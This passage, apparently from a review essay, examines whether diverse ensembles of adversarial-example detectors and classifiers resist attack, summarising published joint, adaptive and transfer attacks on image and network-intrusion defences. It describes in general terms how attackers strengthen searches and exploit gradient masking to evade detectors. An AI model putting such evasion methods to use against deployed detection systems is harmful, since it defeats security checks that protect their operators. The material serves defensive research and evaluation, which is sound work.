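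The strongest-member bound has a counterpart for distortion, since an attacker needs at least as much to beat the ensemble as to beat its strongest member. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, Metzen's detector alone raised the required distortion by 34% and Gong's by less than 5%. Their baseline, the distortion needed to fool the unprotected classifier, was 0.169, so their absolute figures are not comparable with those of He and colleagues. But if Metzen's detector also added 34% to a baseline of 0.11, the attacker would need about 0.15 to beat it. Adding the other two detectors would then have raised the required distortion by only about a fifth.

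Fooling all three detectors together was easy partly because, as He and colleagues suggest, images that fool one detector often fool the others. But roughly four-fifths of the images aimed at Feinman's detector failed to fool Gong's, and about as many failed to fool Metzen's. The joint attack still succeeded easily because, unlike the attacks on single detectors, it searched for images that fool all three.

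### Two ensembles designed to work together

The three detectors came from separate groups and were not designed to work together. He et al. also attacked two defences whose parts were meant to make up for each other's weaknesses.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposes a detector that compares the classifier's answers on an image and on simplified copies of it. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels, and another is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few pixels. If the answers for any two versions differ too much, the system raises an alarm. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, this is tailored diversity, since each simplification targets changes that the other might leave in. Against attackers unaware of the defence, the detector was 99.74% accurate in one test.

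He et al. defeated the combined defence on every image they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this took an average distortion of 4.76, compared with 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 1.38 against the unprotected classifier. Adding the second technique to colour reduction therefore raised the required distortion by 23.3%.

On CIFAR-10, the joint attack needed less distortion than the attack on colour reduction alone (0.601 compared with 0.945). This should be nearly impossible, because an image that passes the combined check gets nearly the same answer with and without colour reduction, so it would almost always beat colour reduction alone too. The attack on colour reduction was probably poor. He and colleagues say that colour reduction hides the information the optimiser needs, and that their search relied on finding images that worked by chance.

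On CIFAR-10, the classifier's predictions for an image and its simplified copies also differed less for attack images than for ordinary photographs, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225. Any threshold low enough to catch the average attack image would also stop a large share of harmless ones.

Abbasi and Gagné's defence, specialists+1, combines a generalist classifier with specialists that each recognise only some of the classes. For each of the ten digits, one specialist learns the digits that attacks most often turn it into and another learns the rest, which makes 20 specialists. An attacker should find it hard to fool all 21 classifiers in the same way, and the system can reject any image on which they disagree.

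The joint attack made the generalist and every relevant specialist agree on a wrong digit, again for every image. It needed an average distortion of 2.50, which He and colleagues report as 81.2% more than for a single classifier. That is the largest gain from combining defences in their paper, but it probably overstates the benefit. The baseline appears to be the 1.38 from the squeezing experiments, where any wrong digit counted as a success. The joint attack had to produce a particular wrong digit chosen at random, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner needed a distortion of 2.05 to do that against a different digit classifier with no defence. Compared with that figure, the specialists raised the required distortion by about 22%.

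The specialists were also weakest against the confusions they were meant to handle. When the attack targeted a digit commonly confused with the true one, it needed only 1.86 on average. A later version, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), claims that attackers with full knowledge succeed considerably less often against its ensemble than against one network or a plain ensemble.

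### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner, whose study supplied the attack method, tested all three of the ensemble's detectors and seven other detection methods. They used an attacker unaware of the detector, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew how it was trained but not its parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had claimed, even against the unaware attacker, because the designers had tested them on weaker attacks. One was an ensemble under the any-alarm rule, a chain of simple classifiers that each examine a different layer of the network. In the original tests, the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless images. False alarms accumulated along the chain, and the whole ensemble rejected 98%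 of harmless images.

The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten methods. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

Attackers did nearly as well without knowing the detector's parameters. To imitate an attacker who trains a copy of the detector, Carlini and Wagner trained two versions of Metzen's detector on separate halves of the data and attacked one. On digits, 84% of the attacks also worked on the other, and accepting 28% more distortion raised this to 98%.

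Feinman and colleagues' second signal, which He and colleagues left out of their ensemble, held up best. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with full knowledge of the detector, it still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They then found that the attack's objective was unsuitable for the optimiser, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. Even so, the detector raised the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. An ensemble that included it might have required much more distortion than 0.18, although most of the increase would then be due to that one detector.

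### What extra distortion is worth

Whether the rise from 0.11 to 0.18 helps the defender depends on what stops the attacker from altering the image more. If the alteration has to escape a person's notice, the ensemble achieves very little, because Carlini and Wagner judged changes to CIFAR-10 images imperceptible even at 1.1, six times as much. For the digits, they thought people would begin to notice changes at 3.81, so the 4.76 that feature squeezing required may give some protection, although He and colleagues call that amount very small.

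If no person looks at the images, the attacker loses nothing by altering them visibly. Forcing the attacker to add more distortion then helps the defence only if the distortion spoils the image for the attacker's purpose, or if another check limits how much an image can differ from a known original.

Averages also understate the danger when the attacker can choose which image to start from. Against the combined version of feature squeezing, one CIFAR-10 photograph needed a distortion of only 0.117, about a fifth of the average. One digit got past the specialists with a distortion of 0.587.

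He et al. sampled 100 test images from each dataset and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong. A figure such as 51% in their matrix therefore has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which carries over to the bounds on the ensemble's catch rates. The difference between 43% and 51% could easily be due to chance. The joint attack's success is more certain, because a larger sample would only make the distortion figure more precise.

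Carlini and Wagner traced one detector's success on images of digits to the border pixels, which are nearly always black in the originals and slightly lighter after an attack. On CIFAR-10, the same detector found no difference between original and attacked images. They recommend testing on more than digits and reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless images.

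He and colleagues also gave their attacker full knowledge of every detector. A real attacker may know less, but the experiment with copies suggests that knowing the training method helps an attacker a lot. They tested only one trio of unrelated detectors. Two were similar and the third was ineffective on these images, so the result does not rule out a better trio.

### Detectors since then

Direct attacks have become more common in testing. *GeoDetect* (2026) and *USAD* (2026) both describe attacks that optimise against the classifier and the detector together. *GraphRectify* (2026) does the same, on the grounds that attackers who know about a detector can often evade it, even when it looks reliable against attackers who don't.

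Researchers also often train a detector on one attack method and test it on others. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains on one method, tests on four more, and treats attacks that take the detector into account as a separate test. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses a similar test across methods and describes it as measuring robustness to unseen attacks. This differs from robustness as defined here, because an attack can be new to a detector without being designed to evade it.

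Training against direct attacks makes a large difference, as Metzen and colleagues' hardening suggested, but it has not solved the problem. *Learning to Verify* (2026) presents a detector that beat its competitors under direct attack. Such training reduced the share of direct attacks that got past it from 99.8% to 53.8%.

Detectors of AI-generated pictures have failed in similar ways. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked three detectors that judge a picture by how well a generative model can reconstruct it, and their accuracy fell to nearly 0%. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an attack that targets the reconstruction step shared by three such detectors and needs no access to any particular one. Changes of 3 or 4 levels out of 255 were generally enough to make all three do no better than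 guessing. An ensemble of detectors that share a component offers little protection against an attack on that component.

The closest modern counterpart to the 2017 matrix is in *RAID* (2025), for which Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random generated image above a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Direct attacks that changed each colour value by up to 16 levels, which can be visible, lowered every detector's score to 0.05 or below.

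Transferred attacks were much less effective. At least one other detector was almost unaffected whichever one Eddoubi and colleagues targeted. Attacks on the three detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, left two convolutional detectors at 0.93 or higher. An operator who saw only those results would have good reason to combine the two types.

Eddoubi and colleagues then attacked six detectors jointly and scored the seventh, which they had left out of the attack. Its score fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which detector it was. The two convolutional detectors fell to 0.13 and 0.26. Similarity between detectors explains part of this, because each had a close relative among the six, and attacking that relative alone lowered the score even further. But the joint attacker did not need to know which family the left-out detector belonged to.

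They also used images optimised against all seven to test five detectors that other groups had trained independently. Two detectors' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.34 and from 0.78 to 0.15. The other three scores fell by between 20% and 25% and stayed above 0.5. A detector from outside the attacked group can therefore be of some use against an attacker who has no access to it, though Eddoubi and colleagues warn that withstanding these images does not prove that a detector would withstand attacks optimised against it.

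## Ensembles trained to be diverse

The 2017 ensembles used components chosen by hand or divided the work among them. From 2019, several groups instead made diversity a goal of training, so that the members of an ensemble would develop different weaknesses. If diversity produces robustness, the effect should appear in these ensembles.

Most ensembles trained to be diverse are image classifiers, whose members jointly label a picture instead of raising an alarm. They are still relevant to detectors because some researchers also used disagreement among the members as a sign of attack. Researchers usually report these classifiers' accuracy under attack, which is the share of attacked images that the ensemble still labels correctly. The strongest-member bound assumes the any-alarm rule, so it does not apply to most of these ensembles, which average their members' predictions.

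### Agreeing on the right label only

Older measures of diversity assess whether members make different mistakes. Modern networks make few mistakes on their training data, and pushing them to make different ones would reduce accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which lets members agree on the right label and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong ones.

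Suppose two networks classify a picture of a dog, and each gives "dog" a probability of 80%. If both assign the other 20% to "cat", an attacker who pushes the picture towards "cat" will probably fool both. If one assigns it to "truck" instead, the same push should work less well on that network.

To measure this, Pang and colleagues list each member's probabilities for the wrong labels and scale the list to a vector of length 1. These vectors are the columns of a matrix M, and the ensemble's diversity on that image is

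ED = det(MᵀM)

This is the square of the volume that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are the same. In the dog example, ED is 0 if both networks put their 20% on "cat" and 1 if they put it on different labels. If one puts it all on "cat" and the other splits it evenly between "cat" and "truck", ED is 0.5.

Training minimises

(sum of the members' ordinary losses) − α·H − β·log(ED)

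where α and β are weights and H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which rises as the probability spreads over more labels. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term has no effect on the ideal solution without the entropy term. The ordinary loss pushes the probability of the true label towards 100%, and ED depends only on how a member divides the remainder, not on its size. Without the entropy term, the remainder shrinks to nothing. With three networks, ten labels and α = 2, their formula puts the ideal probability of the true label at about 59%. Each network then divides the remaining 41% among three wrong labels of its own.

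ADP does not work for an ordinary detector, which classifies each input as either "attack" or "harmless". Each input has only one wrong class, so every member's vector is the same and ED is always 0.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five ADP-trained networks was more accurate than one of five ordinary networks under every attack that Pang and colleagues tried. Accuracy rose from 37.4% to 44.2% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest. Under the elastic-net attack, which favours changes to a few colour values, it rose from 20.4% to 65.3%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. With three networks, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.4% to 48.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 11.7% to 18.3% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels.

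Pang and colleagues also built a transfer matrix for the members and found that attacks transferred less between them after ADP training, which is evidence of diversity. They meant the accuracy figures as evidence of robustness, since the attacker knew everything about the ensemble and attacked it as a whole.

### Attacks that stopped too early

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including ADP and two other ensembles. Nearly all the designers had already tested their defences with attacks designed to account for them. The paper's new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen.

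Two of ADP's published results suggested that the searches for attacks had stopped before finding the best one. First, the ensemble did better than a leading network trained on attacked images (30.4% compared with 27.8%), which was unlikely for a method that never used such images. Second, PGD tended to do worse than an attack that differed from it only in its starting point.

The original PGD search took ten steps, each a tenth of the largest change allowed. A colour value that started at its original level could therefore reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction, which left no spare steps to correct a wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the search in stages and ran it on the released three-network ensemble, for which Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4%. They kept the same limit on the change, about 2.5 of the 256 levels of each colour value.

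| Search | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second type of search on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of the second search | 0% |

The second type of search starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already mislabels and works back towards the original image. No step in this sequence exploits a flaw specific to ADP. The original joint attack had the right target but stopped too early.

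Pang and colleagues used seven attacks, but three of them are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. A set of attacks, like a set of detectors, can lack diversity, and when several attacks fail for the same reason, their failures are weak evidence of robustness.

Another ensemble uses the idea of error-correcting codes. Each member answers a different yes-or-no question about the label, and the pattern of answers identifies the label even if a few answers are wrong. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 57%, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to under 5%.

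In the original results, this ensemble's accuracy was still almost 40% when the attacker could change every colour value by half its range. That figure cannot be right, because an attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can then label more than about one in ten correctly. The designers had read the graph showing this result as evidence that the robustness was genuine, but the code combined the members' outputs in a numerically unstable way, so the attack could not determine which direction to move in. This problem is called gradient masking. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a defence masks it if following it no longer leads towards nearby adversarial images.

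The third ensemble took a majority vote among networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. A simple attack on the average of their predictions reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. Its designers had measured 13.5% because they used a shorter attack, even though they allowed changes three times as large.

Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that some version of these techniques improves robustness, but the original tests could not show it.

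### An attacker who copies the ensemble

An ensemble that fails against a fully informed attacker might still stop one with less access. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested ADP and eight other defences against attackers who could not see a defence's parameters. The stronger attacker had between 1% and 100% of the defence's training data. It sent images to the defence, trained a substitute network on the outputs and attacked the substitute.

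ADP did slightly worse than a single undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The error-correcting ensemble did little better. On CIFAR-10 it beat the undefended network only when the attacker had 1% of the data, and on Fashion-MNIST it gained about 7 percentage points on average.

Mahmood and colleagues say they cannot adequately explain ADP's result on CIFAR-10. They built it from larger networks than Pang and colleagues had used, which may have affected the result. Another possible reason is that ADP reduces transfer between members, while the substitute learns to imitate the members' combined answer. An attack on a good imitation of the whole ensemble is close to a joint attack. If so, a transfer matrix of the members cannot predict the ensemble's resistance to attacks from an outside model.

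### Disagreement as an alarm

Large enough changes to an image will defeat any of these classifiers, so Pang and colleagues also used ADP as a detector. They computed ED for each image and used it to filter out attacks. ADP trains the members to have high diversity on ordinary images, so an unusually low ED would suggest an attack. They tested this on 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 attacked ones, and reported that it worked well. The attacks were strong enough to make the classifier wrong nearly every time.

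The main text describes these attacks as stronger versions of the ones aimed at the classifier, and none of them also tries to keep the diversity score normal. They therefore do not test the score's robustness, and in a transfer matrix they would belong in the row for the classifier and the column for the detector. There is reason to doubt that the score is robust, because it depends only on the members' outputs, and Tramèr and colleagues had shown that an attacker can steer those outputs on every image.

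Buffer zones (BUZz) is a defence in which several classifiers each see the image after a different secret transformation, and the system rejects the image unless they all give the same label. This resembles the any-alarm rule, with one dissenting vote as the alarm. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the version with eight classifiers stopped far more attacks than the undefended network. Under one attack, it gained 66.7 percentage points, compared with 31.9 for the next-best defence.

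BUZz achieved this while losing about 17 points of accuracy on unaltered images, presumably in part because of false alarms. Mahmood and van Dijk are also among its designers. More importantly, the attacker had no access to the classifiers or their transformations, so the test is evidence of diversity, not robustness.

The attacker may also have been weaker than it could have been. When Mahmood and colleagues trained the substitute, they discarded every image that BUZz rejected, which left the attacker with less data. They say it is an open question whether an attacker who used the rejected images would do better. Tramèr and colleagues similarly leave it to their readers to work out whether the error-correcting ensemble would be more robust if it rejected every image for which its answers did not exactly match a code.

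### Pulling the gradients apart

ADP changes what the members predict. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients instead. If two networks' gradients point the same way, a small change that raises one network's loss will tend to raise the other's too. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises this:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

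The sum covers every pair of members, and cos(gₐ, g_b) is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Every pair can be exactly opposite only when the ensemble has two members. With N members, the average cosine cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five members.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transferred attacks, which they built on a separate ensemble with the same architecture and training data. For five networks on CIFAR-10, GAL raised accuracy under one attack from 8.6% to 67.7%. But an attacker would choose the most effective attack, and a different one reduced the GAL ensemble's accuracy to 50.0%. When the attacker could change each colour value three times as much, the best attack reduced accuracy to 11.7%, compared with 3.2% for the ordinary ensemble.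 GAL also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

These are real gains in diversity, and Kariyappa and Qureshi claim protection only against transferred attacks. Simple geometry suggests how much protection to expect against a joint attack. Suppose N members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, and each member's loss rises linearly. An attacker can move in the direction at equal angles to all the gradients, where every loss rises at 1/√N of its fastest rate. Raising all the losses by a given amount then takes √N times as much distortion as raising one, which is 41% more for two members and 124% more for five.

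If the gradients cancel out completely, no small step raises every member's loss at once. A larger step still might, because a gradient describes the loss only near the original image. The earlier study of large image classifiers found that different models can have almost perpendicular gradients and still have decision boundaries that line up closely.

### Why the models must also be smooth

*TRS* (2021) tries to close this gap. As *LOTOS* (2024) summarises the argument, the gradients must point in different directions and also change slowly from one image to the next (smoothness). To encourage both, *TRS* adds a penalty for each pair of members to their ordinary training losses.

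A standard inequality explains why smoothness matters. Suppose network B's gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. If an attacker adds a change δ to an image x, B's loss L satisfies

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + g·δ + (β/2)‖δ‖²

where g is B's gradient at x and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The term g·δ is the increase that the gradient predicts, and the last term limits how far the prediction can be off.

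Suppose that the attacker targets network A by moving a distance of 0.5 straight along A's gradient. If B's gradient g is perpendicular to A's, g·δ is 0 and B's loss rises by at most β/8. This limit is 0.025 for β = 0.2 and 2.5 for β = 20. If g has length 1, a linear estimate gives a rise of 0.5 for a step of the same length along g. The limit for β = 20 is five times that, so perpendicular gradients guarantee almost nothing in this case.

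A has to be smooth as well, because the attacker does not have to follow A's gradient exactly. If A is smooth, the same inequality means that an attack can raise A's loss a lot only by moving a long way along A's gradient, which leaves less of the allowed distance for moving along B's. For example, if an attack has to move 80% of the allowed distance in A's direction, it can move at most 60% in a perpendicular direction, by Pythagoras' theorem.

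This argument shows why transferred attacks are limited, but a joint attacker can still aim halfway between the two gradients. Smoothness helps against that attacker too, because it keeps the gradients from quickly aligning as the attacker moves away from the original image. But it also limits how fast a single member's loss can rise under attack, so a good result for TRS may come as much from stronger members as from more diverse ones.

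### Training on one another's attacks

*DVERGE* (2020) takes a third approach and diversifies the features that attacks exploit. Suppose the training data include a picture of a ship and a picture of a dog. An optimiser alters the ship picture slightly until one layer of network j responds to it as it would to the dog picture. A person still sees a ship, but network j may now classify the picture as a dog. The other networks then train to label the altered picture as a ship.

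*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the training objective. In simplified form, network i minimises

Σ loss(network i's answer to the picture altered for network j, true label)

where the sum covers every network j except i itself. In the language of the transfer matrix, each member trains on attacks from the other members' rows, so *DVERGE* optimises the off-diagonal cells directly. Nothing in the objective trains a network on attacks aimed at itself. It is the purest case of diversity as a training goal, and there is little reason to expect much robustness from it.

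### The methods under direct attack

*On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods under attacks on the whole ensemble. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The last two methods use adversarial training, in which the networks learn from new attacked images generated throughout training.

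| Method | What it diversifies | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | Gradients | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | Predictions for wrong labels | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | Features that attacks exploit | 1.7% | 15.0% |
| TRS | Gradients, with smooth models | 32.6% | 67.3% |
| ADP with adversarial training | Predictions for wrong labels | 42.2% | 77.7% |
| AdvEOAP, Guo and colleagues' method | Predictions on attacked images | 47.9% | 80.5% |

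GAL's 0% accuracy compares with 50% or more against transferred attacks of the same size on the same dataset, although the ensembles were not identical. On handwritten digits, DVERGE's accuracy was 75% against a weak one-step attack but 0% against AutoAttack. Among the methods in the table that don't use adversarial training, only TRS keeps substantial accuracy, which fits the argument about smoothness.

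Most of the robustness in the last two rows comes from adversarial training. Adding it to ADP raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 42.2%. Guo and colleagues also tested their own method with and without the diversity term, using a single strong attack. The term raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 52.0%. The gain was small but consistent across the datasets.

### What diversity can contribute in theory

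Guo and colleagues also worked out how diversity should enter the loss of an ensemble under attack. They define diversity as the average of the members' worst-case losses minus the ensemble's worst-case loss. This is hard to calculate exactly because each loss has its own worst-case change to the image. They prove that the calculation is NP-hard even for two networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

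They therefore treat each network as a straight line near the image. Suppose a network predicts a number f when the true value is y, and an attacker can change the input by at most ε. The worst-case squared error is then

(|f − y| + ε‖∇f‖)²

where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient of the prediction. Expanding this for each member and for their average, then subtracting, gives

ensemble's loss = members' average loss − prediction diversity − gradient diversity − cross diversity

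- Prediction diversity is the average squared gap between a member's prediction and the ensemble's.
- Gradient diversity is ε² times the amount by which the members' average squared gradient length exceeds the ensemble's.
- Cross diversity combines the two. It is 2ε times the amount by which the members' average product of error and gradient length exceeds the ensemble's.

A larger ε gives more weight to the terms that involve gradients. Those terms depend on both the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, but GAL measures only the angles. Guo and colleagues give two pairs of simple functions with the same cosine between their gradients (about −0.45) and the same average loss under attack (24), but the loss of the combined pair is 8 in one case and about 7.2 in the other. In an experiment with up to 12 networks, the ensemble's loss kept falling as they added members, although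 the average cosine and the members' average loss barely changed.

The decomposition also helps to explain the one-point gain. Diversity reduces the ensemble's loss from a level set by the members' own losses. If each member does very badly under attack, as ordinary networks do, the diversity terms have to cancel a very large loss. Adversarial training instead lowers the members' own losses. The result is limited by the straight-line assumption, which can hide the same curvature that made GAL look stronger than it was.

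### Ensemble everything everywhere

AutoAttack can also be too weak. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that builds an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, and extra classifiers make predictions from its intermediate layers as well as the final one. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions while limiting the influence of any one very confident layer.

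The defence had more evidence in its favour than most. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. When they optimised a blank image until the network labelled it a cat, the image developed cat-like features. This often happens with robust networks, and it suggested that an attacker could still get useful information from the gradients.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Their own attacks reduced it to 10.9% and 13.6%, respectively.

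The most informative step was a transferred attack, in which they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version and tested the resulting images on the real defence. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.6%, whereas a direct attack by the same method reduced it only to 54.0%. This is the reversal that the column check is meant to detect, and it showed that CrossMax was masking the gradient. Most of the remaining drop came from averaging over the defence's random noise, taking more steps and changing the attack's objective.

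A second check could have revealed the problem earlier. Researchers can retrain a network's final layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial version nearby, then test whether an attack finds one. The attack used in the original evaluation found one in only 60% of cases.

The first version of the re-evaluation, written by four of the seven authors, had a serious error. Its attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which allowed total changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the mistake. The corrected report withdrew the affected results and added an attack by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, which reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Two separately developed attacks therefore support the corrected conclusion.

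To get the corrected results, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original defence and data. They tested only 100 images from each dataset, but a drop of more than 30 points is too large to be due to chance. They did not test the larger and adversarially trained versions for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher figures, because those models and their training code were not public.

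## Network-intrusion detectors and the attacker without access

Diversity should help most against attackers who cannot inspect the detector they want to fool, and network security is a natural place to test this. A network-intrusion detector monitors an organisation's traffic and raises an alarm when something looks malicious. The organisation has no reason to publish the detector, and the sender may not be able to find out whether it raised an alarm. An outside attacker may therefore have to develop attacks using a substitute detector.

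### One substitute and fourteen other detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) simulated this attacker using 6.3 million records, each summarising one network connection in figures such as the number of packets sent. About 18% of the records were malicious, and these covered 20 kinds of attack.

Alatawi trained 15 detectors to label records as normal or malicious, including linear classifiers, tree-based models and two neural networks, one of which served as the substitute. Alatawi altered malicious records with eight attack methods to make the substitute label them normal, then tested the altered records on the other 14 detectors. The substitute learned from the same data as the other detectors, so this attacker effectively has the defender's training set, which a real outsider might not have.

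The experiment fills in one row of a transfer matrix, in which only the substitute's own cell records a direct attack. Alatawi doesn't list the attack's success rates against individual detectors, but they can be calculated from the catch rates. The substitute caught 92% of the 230,879 unaltered malicious records, and 57% of all malicious records when 205,224 altered ones were added, so it must have missed about 82% of the altered ones.

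| Detector or defence | Attack success rate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute | about 82% | Robustness |
| All 15 detectors, on average | 56% | Mostly diversity |
| LightGBM, the best single detector | about 25% | Diversity |
| Three ensembles of nine detectors | 52–60% | Diversity |
| Detectors trained on altered records, on average | 25% | Diversity, against familiar attacks |
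| An ensemble trained on altered records | 3% | Diversity, against familiar attacks |

The abstract and conclusion give the average for the 15 detectors as 41%, but the detailed results give 56%. The catch rates of the individual detectors imply 56%, so that is probably the right figure.

Models with similar designs did not fail at similar rates. The second neural network was the detector most similar to the substitute, yet it missed only about 32% of the altered records, fewer than any other detector except LightGBM. LightGBM and a random forest both combine many decision trees, but the random forest missed about 71%. LightGBM missed the fewest altered records, but its accuracy figures imply that it also raised false alarms on about 6% of normal traffic, compared with about 1% for the second neural network.

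### What voting and training added

Alatawi combined nine of the detectors that did best on unaltered data, including the substitute. A majority vote missed 60% of the altered records, an average of the members' probabilities missed 55%, and a model trained to combine their outputs missed 52%. The nine members missed about 55% on average, so combining them worked about as well as using a typical member and much worse than using LightGBM alone. Under the any-alarm rule, the nine would have missed at most the 25% that LightGBM missed, but would have stopped at least 6% of normal traffic.

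The averages also hide large differences between attack methods. Against the ensembles, projected gradient descent succeeded 98% of the time, while another method succeeded only 9% of the time. An attacker can find out which methods transfer well by testing them on several models of their own.

Alatawi then retrained the detectors to recognise three classes: normal, malicious and altered malicious records. This lowered the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%. Alatawi reports a reduction of 44.46%, but that is roughly the share of the original rate that remained, and the reduction was about 55%. An ensemble built from many copies of LightGBM and trained in the same way missed 3% of attacks. It stopped every attack from seven of the eight methods but missed 27% of those from the eighth.

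The 3% is hard to interpret as either diversity or robustness. The ensemble trained on more than 800,000 altered records made by the same eight methods, against the same substitute, as the records used to test it. A second classifier could identify the method behind an altered record with 97% accuracy, so the methods leave recognisable traces. Nobody attacked the trained ensemble directly or tested it with a method missing from its training data. Alatawi limits the claim to this set of transferred attacks.

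Most of the improvement probably came from the training rather than from combining models. Alatawi's index rises with accuracy, falls with successful attacks and has a maximum of 1. A single trained LightGBM scored 0.95 on it, and the ensemble scored 0.98. The untrained LightGBM would have scored about 0.85, although on an easier two-class task.

### When the attacker adapts

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, attacked ensembles. Their platform covers 12 detectors, 15 attacks and 8 defences, with five datasets of network traffic, malware and spam. Nine of the detectors are single models, and the other three are an ensemble of neural networks, an ensemble of tree-based models and an ensemble of both.

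On the intrusion data, the tree ensemble did worse than the best single tree model under all six attacks that work on such models. One of these attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a random forest and 51% of the time against the ensemble. The neural ensemble did better than the best single network under 7 of 12 attacks.

But an attacker would choose the most effective attack. That attack succeeded 98.45% of the time against the neural ensemble, and the best attacks on the four single networks succeeded between 98.24% and 99.48% of the time. One of the ensemble's seven wins is also suspect. A single-step attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, while a many-step version succeeded only 58% of the time, which suggests that the longer attack was not working properly.

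Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that mixed two fairly weak attack methods and adjusted the mixture to the detector. This beat an even mixture by about 15% and defeated the ensembles more than half the time on every dataset. A stronger single method had already beaten the tree ensemble and the mixed ensemble more than 96% of the time, so "more than half" greatly understates what an attacker could do.

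Adaptation mattered more for detectors trained on several attack methods at once. On the intrusion data, two existing training schemes stopped at least 98% of attacks from five of six methods, but only 4.91% and 3.88% from the sixth. They stopped the same percentages of attacks from an adaptive attacker. In all the reported results for these schemes, the adaptive attack did exactly as well as the best single method, so adapting amounted to choosing that method. Zhang and colleagues' own scheme stopped 98.19% of the adaptive attacks, but it had been trained to withstand the methods that the attacker could choose from.

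CARE also includes an attacker who crafts attacks on substitute models. Attacks averaged from two substitutes succeeded about 60% of the time against the three targets that contained trees, but less than 10% of the time against a neural network and the neural ensemble. Adjusting the mixture to the target raised average success above 50%, but this requires some feedback from the target.

Defending against these transferred attacks was comparatively easy. Training on attacks transferred from one neural network stopped 80% of them, and training on attacks transferred from the neural ensemble stopped more than 95%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their stronger training scheme was unnecessary against such attacks. These results are good evidence that a defender can do well against attackers without access.

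### Traffic that still has to work

Altering traffic to evade a detector may stop the attack from working, whereas an altered picture is still a picture. For example, an attacker cannot flood a server with only ten packets. The figures in a connection record also depend on one another. If the average packet size rises while the number of packets stays the same, the total number of bytes must rise too.

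*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises a standard account of these limits by Pierazzi and colleagues. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must keep its function, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Changing one feature of a real object often changes others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Experiments that edit features directly therefore overestimate how often real attacks would succeed. Some of the points counted as evasions correspond to no working attack, so the real overlap between two detectors' weaknesses may also be smaller than it appears.

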